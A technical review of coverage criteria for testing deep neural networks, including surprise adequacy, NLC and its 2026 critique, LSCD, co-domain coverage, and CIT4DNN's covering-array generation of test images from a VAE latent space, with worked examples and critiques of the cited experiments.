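Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) estimates how densely the training traces are packed around the new one. For an input x with trace α(x) and N training inputs xᵢ, the estimated density is

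f(x) = (1/N) · Σ K(α(x) − α(xᵢ)),

where K is a bell-shaped function that is largest when two traces coincide. The score is LSA(x) = −log f(x), so an input with a rare trace scores high. Using every neuron would cause numerical problems, so Kim, Feldt and Yoo use one layer at a time and drop neurons whose output barely varies. For a classifier, they compare x only with training inputs that the network assigns to the same class.

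Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) applies only to classifiers. Let a be the training input whose trace is nearest to that of x, among those with the same predicted class. Let b be the training input nearest to a, among those with a different predicted class. Then

DSA(x) = (distance from x to a) / (distance from a to b).

Suppose a network has two neurons. Its training traces are (0, 0) and (1, 0) for one class and (4, 0) for the other. Three tests all fall into the first class:

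- The trace (1, 1) is 1 away from (1, 0), which is 3 away from the other class, so DSA is 0.33.
- The trace (2.5, 0) lies halfway between the classes, and its DSA is 0.5.
- The trace (1, 6) is far from everything, and its DSA is 2.

The tester turns either score into surprise coverage by choosing an upper bound U and dividing the range from 0 to U into n equal intervals. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain at least one test's score. With U = 2 and n = 4, the first two tests share the lowest interval and the third falls in the highest, so coverage is 50%. Each test has one score, so it can cover at most one interval. Kim, Feldt and Yoo used 1,000 intervals, so full coverage would take at least 1,000 tests.

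### Credit for unfamiliar inputs

Kim, Feldt and Yoo designed DSA to favour inputs near the boundary between classes, but in the example, the test far from both classes scores four times as high as the one on the boundary. They write that a good test should be "sufficiently but not overtly surprising", and that a picture of a traffic sign is irrelevant to an animal classifier. Only the formula's upper bound excludes such a picture. They set this bound by hand, and for LSA it ranged from 5 for one steering network to 2,000 for the MNIST classifier.

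Every surprise interval below the bound counts equally, so a suite must include highly unusual inputs to reach full coverage. *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing* (2023), a later article by the same three researchers, proposes measuring an input's adequacy for testing by its "out-of-distribution-ness". Input distribution coverage (IDC), by contrast, rejects out-of-distribution inputs. Both criteria use the training distribution, so a criterion can be distribution-aware without discounting out-of-distribution inputs.

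Kim, Feldt and Yoo also measured how coverage changed when they added artificial images to standard test sets. The table gives the coverage percentages before and after.

| Tested network | Images added | Likelihood-based surprise coverage | Distance-based surprise coverage | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST classifier | 5,000 adversarial | 29.5 → 62.0 | 46.0 → 72.3 | 42.7 → 45.5 |
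| CIFAR-10 classifier | 5,000 adversarial | 46.2 → 63.2 | 66.2 → 84.1 | 26.2 → 27.0 |
| Dave-2, steering | 2,100 from DeepXplore | 30.0 → 76.0 | – | 79.6 → 83.1 |
| Chauffeur, steering | 3,000 from DeepTest | 48.9 → 58.4 | – | 22.1 → 22.8 |

Surprise coverage rose far more than neuron coverage. This doesn't prove that invalid inputs raise surprise coverage, since a person can usually still read an adversarial image, and the experiment had no control that added ordinary images. But the researchers also showed Chauffeur images at three levels of LSA, and those with higher scores tended to be harder for a person to recognise. The upper intervals therefore probably include some images that are merely degraded.

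The same property makes surprise useful for finding errors. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy fell as the researchers included more surprising test images. They also retrained networks on 100 artificial images drawn from either the full range of surprise or one of three narrower ranges. The full range gave the best result in 13 of 23 configurations.

To exclude implausible inputs, a tester could set the upper bound from real images held out of training, for instance at the score that 99.99% of them fall below. This would still miss an abnormal input to which the network responds normally. Kim, Feldt and Yoo found such a case when they used LSA to detect adversarial images made with the Carlini–Wagner attack. The AUROC was 0.995 with the MNIST classifier's first layer but 0.380, worse than guessing, with its last hidden layer, because the adversarial images were less surprising there than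 real ones.

### How NLC measures spread

Neural coverage (NLC) measures the spread of the tests' activations instead of their distance from the training data. Yuan and colleagues presented it in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2023). They argue that the neurons in a layer process features jointly, so a criterion should measure how their outputs vary together. They also wanted to avoid thresholds and intervals, which discard information and make the results depend heavily on how the tester sets them.

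For two neurons i and j, the covariance cov(i, j) is the average, over all tests, of the product of their deviations from their own mean outputs. When i and j are the same neuron, this is the neuron's variance. If layer l has m_l neurons, then

NLC = Σ_l (1/m_l²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|,

where the outer sum runs over the layers and the inner sums over all pairs of neurons within a layer.

If a single layer has two neurons and two tests produce the outputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1), both variances and the covariance are 1, so NLC is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1. Adding two tests with the outputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1) gives a suite that contains every combination of high and low outputs, but the covariance drops to zero and NLC falls to 0.5. Yuan and colleagues knew that the score could decrease, so their implementation updates it only when a test raises it. In this example, it would ignore both new tests.

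### NLC's main experiments

Yuan and colleagues first tested NLC with the suites of noisy copies on which most white-box criteria had failed. On ResNet50, the 10,000 real CIFAR-10 test images added 1.03 to the NLC of the training data, 100,000 noisy copies of 100 images added 0.47, and 10,000 noisy copies added 0.05. The increases followed the same order for all six combinations of image classifier and dataset, and for a text classifier tested on sentences with shuffled words.

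The next experiment compared the test images with adversarial images made from the training data. On ResNet50, one attack added 22.9 to NLC and another 2.4, compared with 1.03 for the real test images, but the adversarial sets were about five times as large. As a control, Yuan and colleagues altered 1,000 test images with the same attacks and kept only alterations that left the network's answer unchanged. These images added 0.20 and 0.13. Yuan and colleagues conclude that NLC responds to mispredictions, whereas neuron boundary coverage responds to any unfamiliar alteration.

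They also used the criteria to guide a search that altered 1,000 starting images step by step and kept each change that raised the score. The table gives the number of mispredictions among the images kept for ResNet50, along with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower values indicate more natural images.

| Search guided by | CIFAR-10, mispredictions / images kept | CIFAR-10, FID | ImageNet, mispredictions / images kept | ImageNet, FID |
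|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random changes) | 4,730 / 10,000 | 185.6 | 6,448 / 10,000 | 131.9 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 / 1,817 | 176.6 | 3,309 / 4,157 | 99.4 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 73 / 93 | 350.7 | 7,246 / 10,000 | 100.4 |
| NLC | 8,716 / 10,000 | 167.9 | 9,975 / 10,000 | 98.9 |

NLC produced the most mispredictions on both datasets. The comparison with random changes is uneven because the random search skipped a check that limited how much an image could change.

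Yuan and colleagues also conclude that surprise coverage pushes the search towards unrecognisable images. This fits the definition of surprise coverage, but these figures are weak evidence for it. The high FID on CIFAR-10 comes from only 93 images, and small samples inflate FID. On ImageNet, the searches using surprise coverage and NLC both kept 10,000 images, and their FIDs were almost the same.

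In the NLC paper's subtitle, "distribution-aware" refers to the distribution of a layer's outputs. The formula doesn't check whether inputs are plausible, and variance is very sensitive to extremes. If a neuron's outputs on 100 tests have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, one more test with an output of 10 raises the variance to about 1.97. A single invalid image that strongly activates many neurons could therefore raise NLC more than many realistic ones.

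### The 2026 review of NLC

In January 2026, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues published a critical review of NLC. Two of them, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had helped propose surprise adequacy, one of the criteria NLC had outperformed.

Their main objection is that NLC lacks basic properties of a coverage criterion. If two tests give a neuron the outputs 10 and −10, its variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although a larger suite should never have lower coverage. Updating the score only when it rises prevents the fall but makes the result depend on the order of the tests. The final value is 100 if the tests with outputs of 5 and −5 come last, but 62.5 if they come first, because all four tests then count towards the variance.

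To measure this effect, the reviewers shuffled the standard test sets 20 times and recalculated NLC each time. The gap between the highest and lowest values was 0.8% to 4.2% of the highest on CIFAR-10 and 7.5% to 10.4% on ImageNet. Gaps this large could easily reverse the ranking of two similar suites or hide the effect of a few hundred new tests, but they would not change the ranking of real images and noisy copies, whose scores differed by a factor of two or more.

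NLC also has no maximum, so it can't be expressed as a percentage or used to decide when to stop testing. Yuan and colleagues defended this choice in the original paper, pointing out that CIFAR-10's training images alone can bring ResNet to 100% neuron coverage, which doesn't mean that testing is complete. They advise developers to raise NLC as high as they can. The reviewers accept that this works for guiding an automatic search, but not for deciding whether a test suite is adequate.

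Another objection is that the sum of absolute covariances counts each pair of neurons twice and discards the pattern of correlations. The reviewers give two covariance matrices with the same sum, 16, although different neurons are correlated in each. They propose using the determinant, which measures the volume over which the outputs spread and is 56 for one matrix and 48 for the other. It also works better in the two-neuron example above, where it rises from 0 to 1 when the two missing combinations are added. However, the determinant is zero whenever any neuron in the layer gives the same output on every test. The reviewers acknowledge that it takes longer to compute and would not solve the problems of order and stopping.

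They also measured how much each layer contributes to the total. The last layer accounted for over 89% in every network and dataset they tried, so NLC in effect measures that layer. Covariance grows with the square of the outputs, so a layer with outputs ten times as large contributes a hundred times as much. This probably also helps explain why the same CIFAR-10 test images added 1.03 to NLC on ResNet50 and 404 on VGG16. The reviewers suggest reporting a separate score for each layer.

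Finally, they dispute the rankings that Yuan and colleagues treated as correct. They argue that noisy copies can be diverse, because copies of 100 randomly chosen images produced histograms of neuron activity that closely matched those of the full test set. This is a weak counterexample, because a random sample tends to match the average of the set it comes from, and it can do so without much variety.

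Finally, they tested the assumption that harmless adversarial alterations make a weak test suite. The original CIFAR-10 test set exposed 44 of 101 mutants and an altered version exposed 46, so the altered images are not useless. But the reviewers appear to have altered the whole test set, while Yuan and colleagues altered only a tenth of it, so the result doesn't directly contradict the assumption. The reviewers raise no such objection to the search experiment, which they consider properly designed.

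Ren and colleagues tested coverage criteria, including NLC, on language models and likewise found that a variant of NLC was sensitive to the order of the tests. Across the criteria they tried, inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise. They infer that coverage increased mostly because the inputs were new, not because they caused errors.

### Distance from the class centres

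Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Space Class Dispersion*, proposed a simpler score. Its latent space is the tested network's last layer before the class probabilities, which has one neuron per class. Latent space class dispersion (LSCD) measures how far the test images of each class lie from the centre of that class:

LSCD = (1/C) · Σᵢ (average distance from cᵢ to the test images of class i),

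where C is the number of classes and cᵢ is the average position of the training images of class i. A tester needs the correct label of every test image to calculate it.

For the MNIST classifier, LSCD was 25.1 on the training images and 25.3 on the test images. It was about 57 on "corner cases", images that Vekariya and colleagues altered until the network misclassified them. Corner cases also had higher LSCD on SVHN and on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic sign images. On SVHN, however, distance-based surprise coverage was lower for the corner cases than for the ordinary test images. But the researchers chose the corner cases because the network misclassified them, and a misclassified image tends to lie far from the centre of its true class.

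Vekariya and colleagues' main result is that LSCD correlates with a mutation score across 129 mutants of the three classifiers. The correlation averaged 0.874, compared with 0.251 for distance-based surprise coverage. They conclude that LSCD can replace mutation testing as a measure of test quality, with far less computation. Calculating LSCD for all the mutants took 2 minutes and 45 seconds, compared with about 100 minutes for surprise coverage.

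However, each point in this correlation is a mutant, not a test suite. The mutation score here is the share of test images on which a mutant disagrees with the original network. Since the original networks were 93% to 99.7% accurate, that share is close to the mutant's error rate. So plain accuracy correlated even more strongly with the mutation score, at −0.954, and calculating LSCD already requires the labels needed for accuracy. The result shows that LSCD can identify badly damaged networks. Testing whether it can identify good test suites would require keeping the network fixed and varying the suite.

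LSCD is also an average, so it doesn't measure coverage. A suite of one remote image per class, each copied a thousand times, would score higher than a varied suite of ordinary images. An implausible image can also be as remote as a difficult one, so Vekariya and colleagues had to check their corner cases with a separate VAE. The VAE accepted 99.56% of them, but its cut-off was lenient, meant to reject only one ordinary image in 10,000.

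### Choosing between the spaces

Coverage can also be measured on the network's final output, which requires no access to its neurons. *Robust Black-box Testing of Deep Neural Networks using Co-Domain Coverage* (Gupta, Saha and Rai, 2024) uses a grid with one row per class and one column per interval of the network's confidence in its chosen class. Co-domain coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one test. With ten columns, if the network labels a picture of a ship as a truck with a probability of 0.689, the picture covers the cell in the truck row between 0.6 and 0.7.

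| Criterion | Coordinates of a test | Maximum score | Effect of implausible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | Means from a separate VAE | 100% | None if the filter rejects them |
| Surprise coverage | Neuron outputs, reduced to one distance | 100%, below a chosen bound | Count up to the bound |
| NLC | Neuron outputs in every layer | None | Can raise the score sharply |
| LSCD | Outputs of the last layer | None | Can raise the score |
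| Co-domain coverage | Predicted class and its probability | 100% of feasible cells | Count like any other input |

The strongest argument for internal features is that they reflect what affects the network's decisions. A VAE may use several dimensions for the background of a photograph because the background takes up many pixels, and IDC will then require tests for every combination of backgrounds. If the tested network has learned to ignore backgrounds, those tests barely change its internal features, so they add little coverage measured on those features. This advantage doesn't always improve fault prediction. When Abbasishahkoo and colleagues predicted fault detection from coverage, IDC and distance-based surprise coverage had almost the same average error.

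Internal features also share the network's blind spots. A driving network might ignore the colour of traffic lights, perhaps because the position of the lit lamp was always enough in training. Two images that differ only in that colour would then produce the same internal features. Once a suite contained one of them, the other would add no coverage, so a tester who selects images by coverage would discard the test that could reveal the fault. Training a VAE to reconstruct the images encourages it to encode the colour. The VAE may share blind spots caused by gaps in the training data, but it is less likely to share the tested network's other blind spots.

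Counting a feasible domain is easier in a VAE's latent space, where the designer chooses the prior. Nobody chooses the distribution of a tested network's neuron outputs, so a tester has to estimate it. One version of surprise adequacy uses the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each distance by how much the features vary. If the features were normally distributed, these distances would follow the chi distribution that IDC uses, and a tester could calculate a cut-off in the same way. But ReLU neurons often output exactly zero, so a normal distribution fits their outputs poorly.

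Co-domain coverage does have a countable domain. With ten classes, the most probable class must have a probability of at least 0.1, so a grid with 100 columns has ten impossible cells in each row and a total of 900 feasible cells. However, this total counts possible outputs, not plausible inputs. When Gupta and colleagues used the criterion to guide a search for tests, they relied on a separate check to keep the images valid.

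Surprise coverage does not require training a VAE, but it needs the network's traces for the training data. With ImageNet's million training images, Yuan and colleagues found that distance-based surprise coverage took over 12 hours to compute for one test suite.

*ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that runs IDC, both kinds of surprise coverage, neuron coverage and mutation scores through the same interface. The paper reports no comparison of the criteria, but the tool should make one much easier. The paper's description of IDC covers the VAE and the counting of combinations but doesn't mention an out-of-distribution filter, so anyone using the tool to study invalid inputs should first check whether it applies one.

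## Can tests be built to reach full coverage?

A tester who finds gaps in a suite's coverage can look for real images that fill them or generate new ones with a decoder. In the dSprites example, two decoded images completed one-way coverage. *CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to whole test suites. Its tool, of the same name, uses a VAE to generate images according to a plan that includes every t-way combination, so the paper describes the coverage as 100% "by construction".

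### Covering arrays

The plan is a covering array, a table with one column per variable and one row per test. Any t columns of the table contain every combination of t values at least once. This one has t = 2 and three latent dimensions, each divided into a low half and a high half:

| Test | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | low | low |
| 2 | low | high | high |
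| 3 | high | low | high |
| 4 | high | high | low |

Every pair of columns contains low–low, low–high, high–low and high–high, so four tests cover all 12 two-way combinations. Covering every three-way combination would take eight tests.

Covering arrays suit conventional software because, according to the US standards agency NIST, most failures are triggered by one factor or two interacting ones, and no known failure involves more than six. This may not hold for latent dimensions, which can each mix several features. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that combinatorial methods for deep learning have focused on diversity and coverage, not on predicting how interactions affect a network's behaviour.

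### From a row to an image

CIT4DNN works in four steps:

1. It sets up the intervals and the density shell in the same way as IDC.
2. A greedy algorithm builds the covering array. A constraint solver checks that each row's intervals contain at least one vector inside the density shell.
3. For each row, the tool picks a random point in every interval. If the resulting vector is too short or too long, the solver finds another one in the same intervals that fits the shell.
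4. The decoder turns each vector into an image.

All dimensions have the same intervals, so shuffling the columns of an array produces another valid array. A tester can shuffle columns to generate more tests with little extra computation, or reuse an array for any dataset whose VAE has the same number of dimensions.

Dola and colleagues give an example with two dimensions, four intervals and t = 1. The vectors must have lengths between 2.898 and 3.255. A row that puts both coordinates in the middle intervals is infeasible, because such a vector is at most 0.95 long. A row with interval 2 (−0.67 to 0) and interval 4 (above 0.67) is feasible, but a random point there will usually be too short. The solver then looks for squared coordinates v₁ and v₂ that satisfy

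0 < v₁ ≤ 0.45, 0.45 ≤ v₂ ≤ 10.6 and 8.4 ≤ v₁ + v₂ ≤ 10.6.

One solution is v₁ = 0.04 and v₂ = 9. Taking square roots and restoring the signs gives the vector (−0.2, 3).

The paper states that this shell requires six rows, but four are enough: (1, 2), (4, 3), (2, 4) and (3, 1). The greedy algorithm finds a valid array, though not necessarily the smallest.

### Isolating rare inputs

A tester can also give CIT4DNN two target densities, such as 0.9999 and 0.999999. The tool then keeps only vectors inside the larger shell but outside the smaller one. These vectors lie in two thin shells, one near the centre and one far out, which together hold about 0.01% of the probability. For the MNIST VAE, which has nine informative dimensions, vectors in the near shell have lengths from 0.44 to 0.75 and those in the far shell have lengths from 5.95 to 6.81, compared with about 2.9 for a typical vector.

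Rare inputs are worth testing because a network has seen few of them in training and may fail on them. Dola and colleagues cite a fatal crash in which Tesla's Autopilot did not detect the white side of a trailer against a bright sky. Random sampling rarely reaches the shells that contain these inputs. In an hour it produced 1.5 billion vectors for MNIST, of which 158,000 fell in the shells and covered 88% of the combinations. Dola and colleagues report that CIT4DNN reached full coverage with about 16,000 vectors in 74 seconds.

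However, vector length is a crude measure of rarity. A vector near the centre has no extreme coordinates, so it may decode to an unremarkable image, and an unusual combination of features can have an ordinary length. The decoder also gets little training in these shells. If MNIST's 60,000 training images followed the prior, only about six would fall there. *LDC-VAE* (2021) warns that images decoded from regions not covered in training may be poor.

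### Disagreements between networks

Dola and colleagues tested the tool on five image datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, TaxiNet (runway images for estimating an aircraft's heading) and images from Udacity's driving simulator. They used two-stage VAEs, 20 intervals and t = 3.

The generated images have no labels, so the researchers ran two networks on each image and counted a fault whenever the networks disagreed. For TaxiNet and Udacity, the two outputs had to have opposite signs and differ by more than 5% of the output range. These counts may include images with no correct answer, and they miss errors that both networks share. They also don't group failures by cause.

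The table compares tests from the central 99% of the latent distribution with tests from the rare shells between 0.9999 and 0.999999. The last column is an upper limit on how often the classifiers disagree. It is calculated from their error rates, because two classifiers can disagree on a correctly labelled image only if at least one is wrong.

| Dataset | Central tests | Disagreements | Rare tests | Disagreements | Limit for real test images |
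|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14,658 | 5.2% | 16,073 | 19.6% | 2.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 17,777 | 24.4% | 18,366 | 27.0% | 14.2% |
| SVHN | 29,702 | 18.6% | 29,717 | 24.6% | 8.3% |
| TaxiNet | 13,504 | 12.9% | 15,446 | 17.0% | – |
| Udacity | 26,028 | 6.0% | 26,071 | 6.0% | – |

Dola and colleagues conclude that faults become more common as inputs become rarer. The disagreement rate nearly quadrupled on MNIST and rose less on three other datasets, but did not change on Udacity.

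Even the central tests caused far more disagreements than real images could. Unusual combinations are unlikely to explain this. The intervals are equally probable, so the array samples the central region about as evenly as random sampling would. The generated images are a more likely cause, since some may be blurred or fall between two classes.

Random sampling also reached full coverage of the central region, but it needed 3.3 to 7.2 times as many tests as CIT4DNN. With the same number of tests as CIT4DNN, random sampling would cover about 84% of the combinations for MNIST (14,658 tests) and about 98% for SVHN (29,702 tests), according to the formula for evenly spread tests. The study doesn't report how many disagreements the random tests produced, so it doesn't show whether planning the combinations helps to find more faults.

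The researchers did count disagreements for SINVAD, an earlier tool that searches a VAE's latent space. On MNIST, SINVAD found 842 disagreements in five hours, while CIT4DNN found 671 in one pass and 1,339 in two passes that took 50 seconds. In the rare region between 0.99 and 0.9999, CIT4DNN found over 50 times as many disagreements as SINVAD on every dataset they compared, but SINVAD was not designed to target that region.

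A newer method, described in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, finds more disagreements than either. It moves a real image's latent code partway towards that of an image from another class. With 10,000 tests per method, it found 2,756 disagreements on MNIST (compared with 718 for CIT4DNN), 4,726 on Fashion-MNIST (compared with 2,696) and 4,991 on SVHN (compared with 2,463). The paper argues that CIT4DNN spreads its tests over many combinations instead of concentrating on regions where networks are uncertain.

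But moving an image towards another class can also make its correct label unclear. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2025) acknowledge this risk in *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation*, and they train additional networks to keep the images realistic.

### Are the generated images valid?

Dola and colleagues compared CIT4DNN's images with random images from the same VAEs, using three automated measures of realism and variety. The scores were similar, so following a covering array did not make the images less realistic. They also inspected samples by eye. These checks covered only the central 99%, not the rare shells, and nobody labelled the images to find out which network was right.

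One of the automated measures is the share of real test images that have a generated image nearby in a separate feature space. For random samples from the VAEs, this share was 75% on MNIST, 57% on Fashion-MNIST and 27% on Udacity. A test suite can therefore cover every combination in a VAE's latent space and still miss much of the variety in real images.

Other studies give mixed evidence on whether generated inputs are valid. *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* reports that SINVAD's VAE-based input space matches human judgements of realism well. Guo and colleagues write that black-box methods often have trouble keeping generated inputs meaningful, particularly when they manipulate latent spaces.

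*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) describes an earlier human assessment by Riccio and Tonella. They found that generated inputs that cause failures are more likely to be invalid when the tested network is good. This may be because a good network fails on few valid inputs, so invalid ones make up a larger share of its failures. This is a particular concern for the MNIST result because both classifiers were about 99% accurate on real digits.

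### What the 100% refers to

The coverage figure is calculated from the latent vectors before decoding, whereas IDC is calculated from images. Dola and colleagues list "100% IDC test adequacy" among their contributions, but they report no IDC score for the decoded images. In the thesis, Dola describes checking that the arrays contain the required combinations and that the vectors satisfy the constraints. Dola also presents CIT4DNN's lack of an encoder as an advantage, because it lets the tool work with other kinds of image generator.

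Even for latent vectors, the claim needs qualifying in the rare shells. The published algorithm builds separate arrays for the near and far shells. SVHN's VAE has 30 informative dimensions, and vectors in its near shell are at most 2.95 long. The outermost intervals begin 1.64 from zero, so a vector in this shell can have at most three coordinates in them, and each test can cover at most one combination of three outermost intervals. There are 4,060 × 8 = 32,480 such combinations, all feasible, so the near shell alone requires at least 32,480 tests.

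The reported suite has only 29,717 tests for both shells, about the size of a single array, so it cannot cover every combination in each shell. The experiment may have used only the far shell, or counted a combination as covered if it appeared in either shell.

### Encoding the images again

A decoded image may not return to its intended cell when it is encoded again. In *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) show that an ordinary VAE does not reliably map its own generated images back to the vectors that produced them. When they repeatedly encoded and decoded a coloured MNIST digit, the image drifted, because training controls the encoder only on the training images and not on the images the decoder can generate. They add a training term that makes the encoder and decoder more consistent with each other.

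*Embrace the Gap* (2022) proves a more favourable result for an idealised case. As the decoder's assumed noise approaches zero, the best possible encoder for a given image maps it back to the vector that generated it. Real decoders have some noise, and a trained encoder may fall short of the best possible one.

A simple linear model with all variables normally distributed suggests how large this effect could be. If the encoder variance in a dimension is s², a coordinate z returns as (1 − s²)z. In a highly informative dimension with s² = 0.1, every coordinate shrinks by a tenth. A coordinate of 1.7, in the outermost of the 20 intervals, returns as 1.53, in the next interval inward. On average, about 67% of coordinates stay in their interval, so about 30% of planned three-way combinations are preserved. In nine dimensions, about 3% of images return to the same cell.

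The coverage score would fall much less than this, because images that miss their planned combinations cover others by accident. For MNIST's central region, the score would probably be near the 84% expected from random vectors. In the far shell, only vectors longer than about 6.6 would return with a length above 5.95. IDC's usual target density is 0.9999, so IDC would not count any image that returns to the rare shells between 0.9999 and 0.999999.

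Real VAEs are not linear, so someone would have to measure the actual loss. *Artifact of CIT4DNN* (ICSE 2024) includes the code and pretrained VAEs, which should make this fairly easy.

### Generating and judging with the same model

Scoring generated tests with the VAE that produced them can hide that VAE's faults. If a broken decoder turned every latent vector into the same grey square, the vectors would still have 100% coverage. Encoding the images again would reveal this failure, because all the squares would land in one cell, but it would not reveal features that the VAE fails to represent. If the VAE does not encode small objects, for example, its tests will not vary them and its coverage score will not require them to. An out-of-distribution filter based on the same VAE may also accept generated images that it should reject.

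The same problem affects comparisons between tools. CIT4DNN had about five times SINVAD's three-way coverage in the central region, but only CIT4DNN was built to maximise that score. Gay, Staats and colleagues raise a related concern about conventional software in *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*. They note that tools can readily generate tests that satisfy a coverage criterion, but that it is less clear how well those tests find faults.

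Dola and colleagues ran one comparison that doesn't depend on the VAE's features. They compared CIT4DNN with DeepHyperion-CS, a tool that varies features chosen by people, which for MNIST are brightness, orientation and pen movement. Over ten repetitions, a CIT4DNN suite of central and rare tests covered combinations of these features better than DeepHyperion-CS did, and took under two minutes instead of an hour. This is good evidence that variety in the latent space produces visible variety in the images. However, a malformed digit can also have an unusual brightness or orientation, so the result doesn't show that the additional images are valid.

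A separately trained VAE would give a more independent coverage score, although both VAEs would share any gaps in the training data. People would need to label a sample of the images, including some from the rare shells, to find out how many disagreements are real mispredictions.
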